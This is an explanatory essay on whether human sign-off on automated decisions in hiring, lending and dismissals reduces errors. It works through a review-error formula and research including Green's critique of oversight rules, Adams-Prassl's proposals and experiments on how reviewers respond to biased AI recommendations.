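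Neither of them would automate everything. Huq rules out machine decisions when historical data is too scarce, when nothing measurable captures what matters, or when the decision has an ethical component. He argues that employers should abandon machine evaluation of employees whose job performance has no good measure. By his criteria, a model might estimate whether a borrower will repay, but it shouldn't decide whether a warehouse worker who has been ill deserves more time.

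### When review adds errors

Huq's claim that a human reviewer can make things worse is easy to check with some arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and suppose that

- the model is wrong in a share $p$ of cases,
- the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the model's errors, and
- the reviewer wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its correct outputs.

The errors left after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

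$$\text{Error after review} = p(1-c) + (1-p)f$$

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, that is, if $pc > (1-p)f$. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects 40% of the model's errors.

| Model's error rate ($p$) | Correct outputs overturned ($f$) | Model's errors | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
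| 10% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 (10.5%) |
| 2% | 1% | 20 | 8 | 9.8 | 21.8 (2.18%) |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 (6.1%) |
| 20% | 5% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 (16%) |

In the first row, the reviewer seems quite good, catching two errors in five and spoiling only one correct output in 20. The total still rises from 100 errors to 105, because there are nine times as many correct outputs to spoil as errors to catch. The second row has a much better model and a much more careful reviewer, but review again raises the total slightly. In the third row, the reviewer from the first row checks the better model, and the number of errors triples.

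Rearranging the condition makes the reason clearer:

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a model is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely. A better model therefore leaves less room for mistaken overrides. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower the share of wrong outputs overturned ($c$). But a reviewer who trusts the model more may override it less often, which would also lower the share of correct outputs overturned ($f$).

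If a manager approves everything, $c$ and $f$ are both zero, so the error rate does not change. Nominal sign-off does no harm by this measure, but the employer pays for it and gets no improvement.

The same condition also determines when review is worth having. With a bad model, almost any attentive reviewer helps. Michigan's MiDAS system marked 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those accusations were false. According to Psyche, human decision-makers working with the system in the same period had a false accusation rate of roughly 44%. That is about half the machine's rate, though Huq points out that it is not much better than a coin toss.

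A deployer can also concentrate review where the model is weakest. If a lender's model is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 20% of those close to the cut-off, the last row of the table applies to the close cases, and reviewing only those would remove 40 errors per 1,000 reviewed. Huq considers a version of this, allowing only people near the threshold to appeal, but remains sceptical, mainly because he doubts that reviewers would correct the right cases. The strength of that objection depends on $c$ and $f$, which could differ between workplaces. A manager who opens the warehouse worker's file would see information missing from the summary, and might well catch far more than 40% of the errors caused by omissions.

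### Human and statistical judgement in hiring

The research behind Huq's view long predates modern AI. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with simple statistical ones and argued for using the statistics. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* explains that the dispute is about how to combine information, not who collects it. An employer who adds up an interview rating and a test score by a fixed formula is using mechanical judgement, even though a person gave the rating. The judgement is holistic if the employer instead weighs the two numbers in their head, however well they can explain the result.

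*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies comparing mechanical combination of data with experts' holistic judgement. Holistic judgement predicted consistently worse, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. Mechanical combination improved prediction of job performance by more than 50%, according to the abstract as reproduced by Decision Science News. That figure is the increase in the correlation between predicted and actual performance, so it doesn't mean half as many bad hires.

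Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Staff hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who seemed to go against its recommendations more often ended up with worse hires on average, which suggests that they were often biased or mistaken rather than acting on useful information the test lacked. The test was far simpler than current AI systems, and the finding concerns managers who chose when to depart from it, not managers who had to examine every case.

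Newer studies compare recruiters with AI more directly. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with about 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores went into the same analysis, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

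The recruiters did worse partly because of familiar human weaknesses. Their scores for the first answer largely determined their scores for the other four, and their scores drifted over the working day. The AI tool's scores had neither problem. Although the AI tool predicted who found a new job better than the recruiters did, neither predicted it well, and the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation.

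*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) reaches a similar result from past applications. It compares a model trained to predict who would be hired with a second model that imitates recruiters' choices of whom to interview. Where the two disagreed, the company hired 17–20% of the candidates the first model favoured and 5–8% of those the second favoured. The comparison covers only applicants who got an interview.

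### The AI interviewer

The largest recent field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), compared human and AI interviews, though it is easy to misread as a comparison of human and machine decisions. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that had received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two.

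Human recruiters made the hiring decision in all three groups, after reviewing the interview and a standardised test. The AI agent only asked the questions. Of the applicants assigned to it, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer, a relative increase of about 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, although the company's recruiters had predicted the opposite.

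Transcripts suggest that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute this to the agent varying less from one interview to the next than a large team of recruiters did, while still responding to each applicant. They also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The experiment therefore supports improving the record on which a person decides. It doesn't test whether the AI should decide alone, and it is as useful to someone who favours human authorisation as to someone who doesn't. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.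 After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the partner company.

### Lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The algorithm and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did worse on riskier and more complex ones, partly because such loans are hard to analyse and partly, it seems, because the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's. The paper's 2020 version gives the sample as 140,000 randomly assigned applications.

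This is strong evidence about decisions made in ordinary times. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic arrived. Many lenders automate more of their decisions above certain credit scores, so the paper compared loans just above and just below those scores. Defaults were about the same under both methods before the pandemic, but after it arrived they rose on the automated loans relative to those decided by people.

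The models were trained on data from a period when credit scores had their usual meaning. Human underwriters could allow for scores inflated by pandemic relief and for industries about to lay people off, and they approved smaller loans for shorter terms. In a wider comparison of lenders, the extra defaults at fully automated lenders were concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes and lower credit scores. Lenders that used both methods moved only a little work to their human underwriters, because they had few to spare and couldn't quickly hire more.

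A lender that wants the more accurate decider therefore can't choose permanently between the model and its underwriters. The model's error rate may change after a shock from what last year's audit found, and a lender that has dismissed its underwriters will have nobody to take over the decisions.

### Accuracy at what?

All these comparisons measure success against a target that somebody chose. Jansen and colleagues measured profit and default, which matter to the lender. The algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates, and a borrower who paid more for the same car might not agree that the algorithm decided better. Khoei's underwriters avoided defaults partly by lending less, which may have disappointed some people who would have repaid.

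In hiring, the targets are even further from what employers say they want. Avery and colleagues counted someone as a success for finding a job anywhere, whether or not they did it well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool they tested, so some of the later employers may have used it too, in which case its scores would have partly influenced the outcome they were being tested against. *Hiring as Exploration* uses being hired as its target, which is the company's own decision.

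Even with a perfect credit model, the lender would still have to choose how much risk to accept. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) adds, citing a 2022 study by Fuster and others, that better credit prediction doesn't necessarily benefit every group of borrowers. But a lender could settle such questions once, when setting its lending policy. These points therefore support human control over the policy's aims more clearly than human approval of every loan.

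The formula has the same limitation because it counts all errors equally. If the 1,000 cases in its first row were all proposed refusals, review would result in loans for 40 people who would repay and 45 who wouldn't. A society that cares more about the first group might consider this worthwhile, although the lender would lose money and some of the 45 would end up with debt they couldn't manage. In hiring, each mistaken override may also deny a better applicant the job.

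### Who bears the errors

An average can improve while some people do worse. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lender. The lender's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so women paid more than their risk justified. As a remedy, the paper tested adding race and gender to the model, which lenders leave out to comply with fair lending laws.

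Human sign-off would probably not have helped those women. A loan officer sees one application at a time, and each woman's price might look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of loans, which is what Huq wants auditors to do. But auditors can miss disparities if they check only the overall results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit of a public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, in which equal overall results hid disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

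It can also be unclear which decider is fairer. In the study by Avery and colleagues, men made up 59% of the applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI tool's. The AI tool's top quarter had more women, but the recruiters' was closer to the mix of people who applied. Which is better depends on how good the applicants were, and a year of LinkedIn data can't establish that. The recorded interviews that the tool scored also roughly halved the share of applicants who continued, and put off women more than men. Measuring accuracy only among those who stayed would miss that loss.

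Cen and Raghavan's worry about a widely shared hiring algorithm applies to accurate systems too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that take turns hiring, each using either its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that any firm can buy. It examines whether the firms do better with the shared ranking, which greater accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

### What a human decision may cost

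The arguments from respect don't rest on error rates, so none of these studies can refute them. Someone who holds that a worker is owed a human decision can accept every figure above, but must still say how many extra mistakes they would tolerate to provide one. In the first row of the table, compulsory review produces five more errors per 1,000 cases. That may be acceptable for dismissals, where the person affected has most to gain from being heard. It is harder to defend for small loans, where an applicant who would have repaid probably cares more about getting the money than about who considered the form.

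## The case for holding institutions responsible instead of individual reviewers

Human review affects the rest of the organisation, which a comparison of the reviewer's errors with the model's leaves out. If a lender's directors believe that loan officers will catch the model's mistakes, they may buy a worse model than they would otherwise accept. When a mistake gets through, the directors can blame the officer who clicked "approve". Some scholars therefore want legal duties to fall on the employer or lender instead of the individual reviewer.

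The rule they criticise is popular. *The right to human decision* notes that political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 official texts, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green writes about governments, but some of the texts also cover private organisations, and he says much of his analysis applies there too.

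### Green's argument

Green reasons as follows:

1. These policies let an organisation use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees its individual outputs.
2. Most research suggests that people do this badly, accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones.
3. The policies therefore allow flawed algorithms into use without fixing the flaws that caused concern.
4. They also shift blame from the leaders and vendors who chose and built the system to the staff who operate it.
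5. So an organisation should have to show, before it uses an algorithm, that both the algorithm and the planned oversight are good enough for the decision.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports that having a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decision-making but made it less accurate, which would worry Green.

Developers of risk-scoring tools often cite the power to override a score as a safeguard. Green replies that if an organisation expects its staff to overrule a tool frequently, it should improve the tool or stop using it. If the tool leaves out something staff must consider in the decision, the organisation should add it. In the warehouse case, that would mean fixing the summaries instead of relying on each manager to find the medical leave.

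Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court doubted the accuracy and fairness of such tools, but let judges use COMPAS in sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and raises all the court's original doubts if it does.

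A similar objection could be made to Kupor's guidance for US agencies, whose test is whether an official could reach the same result from the source documents. But a summary can be useful without changing any decisions if it helps the official find the relevant pages sooner. Green's objection is stronger against scores, which organisations usually buy to change what they decide.

Green argues that human oversight lets organisations take credit for an algorithm's strengths and avoid blame for its weaknesses. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that informs what help jobseekers receive. When people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the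 investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green thinks oversight rules would weaken leaders' accountability even if staff were good reviewers, so this part of his argument depends on a few examples rather than on the experiments. Those examples don't show that leaders would have accepted the blame if there had been no reviewer, since they might have blamed the vendor instead.

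### Why operators get the blame

The phrase "moral crumple zones", which Susienka quotes from Yeung, comes from Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system instead of the person.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. The operators decided badly because they had bad information, much like a manager who sees only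 the six-line summary.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall they could have recovered from. Elish points out that certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The maker of a summarising tool could use a similar defence if it promised only accurate statements and told customers to check the file. By that standard, the manager would be entirely responsible for the failure, because all six lines about the warehouse worker are true.

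Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly immediately after a highly publicised event.

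A wrongly refused loan seldom makes the news, so loan officers are probably safer from public blame than pilots. A dismissed worker normally sues the employer, not the manager. Blame inside the company is the greater danger, because the manager, unlike the Therac-25's technicians, could have looked at the worker's file.

Some critics think human oversight attracts companies partly because it shifts responsibility. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a company can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up a review department, without seriously considering whether to use the technology. The reviewers then have responsibility but no power. Goldenfein (2026) describes oversight rules in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* as a tool managers use to distribute liability, and says the rules' effects depend on the overseer's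 place in the organisation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against "scapegoating" in the law.

### Adams-Prassl's critique

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, criticises the legal right to a human decision. In the abstract of *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he considers the aims behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to support human agency in other ways, by giving people more chances to shape and contest automated decisions.

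Adams-Prassl's earlier outline, *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), gives some of the case against each aim, which the abstract leaves out. Courts and regulators across the EU disagree about when a decision is "solely" automated, and he thinks the SCHUFA judgment added to the confusion. He also argues that technical research doesn't support a general ban, because adding a person can make matters worse. He cites the "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), a term from Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023) for the mistake of assuming that adding a human to an automated system will combine the strengths of both.

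These are good reasons to doubt that Article 22 makes decisions more accurate, and to want clearer drafting. They are weaker objections to the argument from dignity. Susienka could reply that if companies satisfy a rule with nominal sign-offs, this shows that the rule is easy to evade, not that people aren't entitled to a real human decision.

In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl (2026) proposes that employers involve people at several points around the "loop" in which a system produces a decision.

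| Where people come in | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|
| Before the loop | The employer informs and consults workers' representatives about buying, configuring or changing a system |
| In the loop | A person is meaningfully involved in any decision to end someone's employment |
| After the loop | The worker can get written reasons, discuss them with a competent person who has authority, and have errors put right |
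| Above the loop | The employer assesses the system's effects every year and publishes the assessment, minus confidential technical and commercial details |

Despite the conclusion in the abstract, Adams-Prassl still requires a human to decide on dismissals. Adams-Prassl and colleagues explained why in a 2023 version of the proposal. If the law requires human involvement in too many decisions, people tire and start rubber-stamping, so it should reserve the requirement for the most consequential moment in employment. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which adopted parts of their plan, goes a little further by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account.

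His objection is therefore to a general right that covers everything from consumer credit to healthcare. He is milder in an interview for Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, where he says that a human in the loop may be "a good start" but often won't work.

### What an employer or lender would have to do

Green's alternative begins before an organisation adopts an algorithm. The organisation must first check whether society should ban the use outright, as Green believes it should ban police facial recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

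| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. More serious decisions require stronger evidence. The table divides decisions much as Huq's criteria do. A well-tested model might decide on small loans mostly by itself, but people would decide whether to dismiss an employee who has been ill, even if the algorithm were excellent.

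The organisation must also test the oversight. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job, and would presume that oversight doesn't work until the results show otherwise. In effect, he wants employers to measure how often reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them.

Suppose an employer runs such a test on 200 closed cases. In 40 of them, the AI summary omits a fact that would make dismissal wrong, and in the other 160 dismissal is justified. Managers review the summaries and the files in the time they usually have. They catch 10 of the 40 omissions but refuse 8 of the justified dismissals, so review reduces the total number of errors by only 2. If better instructions to the tool cut the omissions from 40 to 10, that change alone would remove 30 errors. An employer that only required a manager's signature would not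 have learned this.

Green would have the organisation keep monitoring after adoption, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Publishing error rates would let outsiders check too, but a lender's ordinary records don't show which refusals were wrong. The lender could estimate how many were by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, and accepting some losses.

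Green's final stage is approval by the public or an elected body. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Private companies have no equivalent elected body. In employment, Adams-Prassl's proposal to consult workers' representatives is a partial substitute, though it gives them no veto. Borrowers rarely have representatives, so a financial regulator would probably have to take on that role.

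Someone must also have the power to withdraw the system. Adams-Prassl would make a system unlawful unless it is necessary for one of a few purposes, such as performing the employment contract, and is a proportionate way to achieve that purpose. An employer whose own assessment showed that the system's summaries misled managers would struggle to meet that test. Withdrawal also has to be practical. Khoei's pandemic study suggests that a lender with few underwriters left can't easily stop using its model.

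Finally, the organisation would remain liable, whoever signed the decision. *Algorithmic management and a new generation of rights at work* (2024) proposes adding joint liability for the companies that develop and market the tools, which would make it harder for an employer and its vendor to blame each other.

### The reply from supporters of sign-off

All these duties concern the system as a whole, and many of them apply before it has assessed anyone. Even if the warehouse employer tested its tool thoroughly and published excellent results, the tool could still omit one worker's medical leave. Audits are good at finding systematic errors, but an auditor reviewing thousands of summaries won't learn that one worker was ill without opening that worker's file.

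Institutions can also treat oversight as a formality. Clyde recalls that Facebook's own research on polarisation reached Mark Zuckerberg, who in Clyde's view failed to make adequate changes. An annual impact assessment could have as little effect, whereas a manager who refuses to sign a dismissal at least stops that one.

The two safeguards are compatible, as Adams-Prassl's proposal for dismissals shows. If the employer has tested its tool and fixed the common omissions, the manager no longer has to make up for a bad system, but can still ask the worker about anything missing from the file and stop a mistaken dismissal before the worker loses any pay. The employer can also learn from refusals what to fix, for example if managers at three warehouses refuse dismissals because the summaries left out medical leave.

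Sign-off adds less to a decision about a small loan, where a quick later review may be enough once the lender has met its institutional duties. In hiring, signing off the shortlist does not help applicants whose applications nobody opened. Adams-Prassl and colleagues point out that these applicants may never realise anything went wrong. Such applicants depend mostly on audits and on organisations with the data and legal standing to bring a claim for them.

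Combining the safeguards revives Green's worry that a signature will shield the employer. Legislators could reduce that risk by providing that a manager's approval is no defence for the company. Green would still allow operators to be held accountable, depending on whether the organisation should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably expect them to oversee it. Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age* raises similar questions about workers under proposed American laws, including whether they have the necessary training and what pressure they face to accept a recommendation. By these standards, a manager could fairly share the blame for missing the medical leave if they had the whole file, two hours to read it and real freedom to refuse, but not if they had five minutes and a target to meet.

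## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Sign-off prevents mistakes only if managers and loan officers notice when an AI output is wrong. Many studies instead measure how much an AI output changes people's choices. Following a correct output does no harm, so influence alone is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors. The more important measures are the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and the share of correct outputs that they overturn, but few studies report both.

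### How people respond to biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a separate group had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person, so every remaining selection had either a White or a non-White majority.

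The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias. Balanced recommendations named one candidate from each group, while severely biased ones named only the two candidates from one group. Moderately biased ones favoured White candidates about as strongly as three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured non-White candidates to the same degree. The table gives the estimated share of scenarios in which participants chose a White majority, based on 1,526 scenarios.

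| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was severely biased, participants followed its recommendations in 85–91% of scenarios. When the bias was moderate, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. Distrust only partly protected participants from this influence. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, a severe bias towards non-White candidates for high-status jobs still cut the share of majority-White selections by about 45 percentage points.

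This is strong evidence that AI recommendations influence people, but it doesn't measure how many errors people catch. The four candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI never chose a worse candidate over a better one. Participants had four minutes and little to separate the CVs, so using the recommendation as a tie-breaker was reasonable. The bias becomes visible only across many scenarios, and each participant saw just one severely biased set of recommendations. A loan officer who sees one application at a time has the same difficulty noticing that a model overcharges women.

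The participants were also members of the public, many with little or no hiring experience, although those with more experience did no better. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a person making the final decision in a biased process will remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about whether a manager would notice that an AI system had misread someone's employment record.

Some participants took an *implicit association test* before screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, as a sign of unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often, but Wilson and colleagues describe this as a trend because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Test scores also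 didn't predict people's choices, so any benefit may have come simply from a reminder about stereotypes. This evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on a five-minute test to protect applicants from a biased tool.

### Recruiters who could search for themselves

A study of working recruiters gives a more favourable picture. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations and then search the database themselves, or ignore the recommendations and only search. They decided whom to contact.

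Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness with a ratio:

$$\text{Fairness ratio} = \frac{\text{share of available women selected}}{\text{share of available men selected}}$$

"Available" means that the person's CV was online that month. If recruiters contacted 10% of the available men and 8% of the available women, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that available men and women were equally likely to be contacted.

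| Candidates | Average fairness ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Top of the AI's list, where recruiters looked at it | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted after recruiters had seen the list and then searched | 0.876 |
| All contacted where recruiters looked at the list | 0.854 |
| All contacted where recruiters ignored the list | 0.813 |

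Selecting from the AI's list raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791, still below the 0.813 that recruiters achieved without AI. The ratio rose by more when recruiters then ran their own searches. If Jobindex had allowed recruiters only to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, women would probably have done slightly worse than with no AI.

It isn't clear why the searches recruiters ran after seeing the list were fairer. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so recruiters were probably not counting women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention helped, because the ratio rose from the candidates recruiters saw in the results, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted.

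Recruiters also chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. The gap between 0.854 and 0.813 may therefore partly reflect different kinds of jobs. The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is better evidence because both figures cover the same vacancies.

The ratio doesn't adjust for qualifications. Men hold about 85% of the CVs in plumbing and sheet metal work, so a list of plumbers with few women isn't necessarily unfair. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired. Candidates responded about as positively to the fairer lists as to the others, which suggests that recruiters didn't make lists fairer by contacting unsuitable people. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the results come from one company's recruiters.

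The Danish recruiters could choose from far more candidates than Wilson and colleagues' participants, who had only five CVs. On average, the recruiters saw about 106 candidates in their results for each vacancy and contacted 23. Their experience supports giving reviewers a way to look beyond the AI output, though it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they corrected.

### Frequent overrides

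People who often override an AI system are not necessarily good at finding its errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

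The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much money to return to a lender. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to decide alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a discriminatory AI that favoured men and Germans, and told those with an AI which kind it was.

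The professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the discriminatory AI. AI recommendations can therefore change who gets the job or loan even when people often reject them.

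Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI every time than they did by making their own choices. Those with an AI earned no more than those without one, so their overrides cost them money overall. Gaudeul and colleagues don't separate the overrides that corrected an error from those that introduced one, but indiscriminate overriding can add more errors than it corrects. For example, if a model is wrong in 15% of 1,000 cases and reviewers reject 45% of its outputs, whether right or wrong, they would correct about 68 errors and add about 383.

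Only a few euros were at stake in each decision, and the professionals saw a table of six characteristics for each applicant instead of a full application. A loan officer with bank statements might find better reasons to disagree with the AI. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on them to object.

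Hoffman and colleagues' study of job tests also linked frequent overrides to worse results in real hiring. It covered more than 300,000 hires, according to Carrier Management (2015). The study compares managers' overall records, so some of their individual exceptions may have been excellent. It also measures the quality of hires mainly by how long they stayed, and managers might care about other things too.

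Some reviewers may perform well even when the average is poor. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use algorithmic risk scores, cites a 2025 finding that some judges outperform the algorithm's recommendations. If loan officers differ as much, a lender could check whose overrides turn out well and send difficult cases to those officers. The lender would need many decisions by each officer to distinguish skill from luck.

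### Checking an output against the documents

Reviewers do better when they can quickly check an AI output against the evidence. The best example comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles. If someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a *default judgment*, which orders them to pay without a hearing. The court must first check the creditor's documents, for example to confirm who owns the debt and that the claim is not too old.

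Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that checks a case file against seven legal requirements, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the relevant lines or tables in the file. The researchers trained 66 law students in the court's procedures and had each review 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Randomly chosen students could use the assistant, and the rest worked from the same files and checklist without it.

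Students with the assistant got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right and spent about a quarter less time on each. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

The results allow a rough estimate of both shares. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong in about 7.3% of checks and the students using it in about 6.3%, or 73 errors per 1,000 checks before review and 63 after. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they corrected at least 37 of the 73. To finish with 63 errors, they must also have overturned at least 27 of the 927 correct answers, or about 3%. On these figures, they were at least 14 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, which was just enough to reduce the total number of errors.

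The citations probably helped because a student could check a date or an address in seconds. Students did less well when the task required more reasoning. Six of the case reviews involved a flaw in the record of who had owned the debt, and students missed it in half of them, with or without the assistant.

Citations would not have been enough in the warehouse case, because the six lines are accurate but leave out relevant information. The Los Angeles assistant had an advantage here because legal experts had decided in advance which questions it must answer. An employer could similarly make this kind of omission easy to notice by requiring an answer, with a citation, to "Was the worker on leave at any time during or shortly before the fall in output?"

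Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original document cut their reading time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. For a manager who must read a 40-page file, AI highlighting may be more useful than a summary.

### Human and AI performance together

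The largest collection of evidence covers many kinds of work besides reviewing decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized improvement. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.35 standard deviations.

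These findings are compatible. If a loan officer is right 70% of the time, a model 90% and the two together 80%, the officer decides better with the model than without it, but less accurately than the model alone. A lender that compares its officers only with their own earlier performance would see that they had improved but not that the model alone was more accurate.
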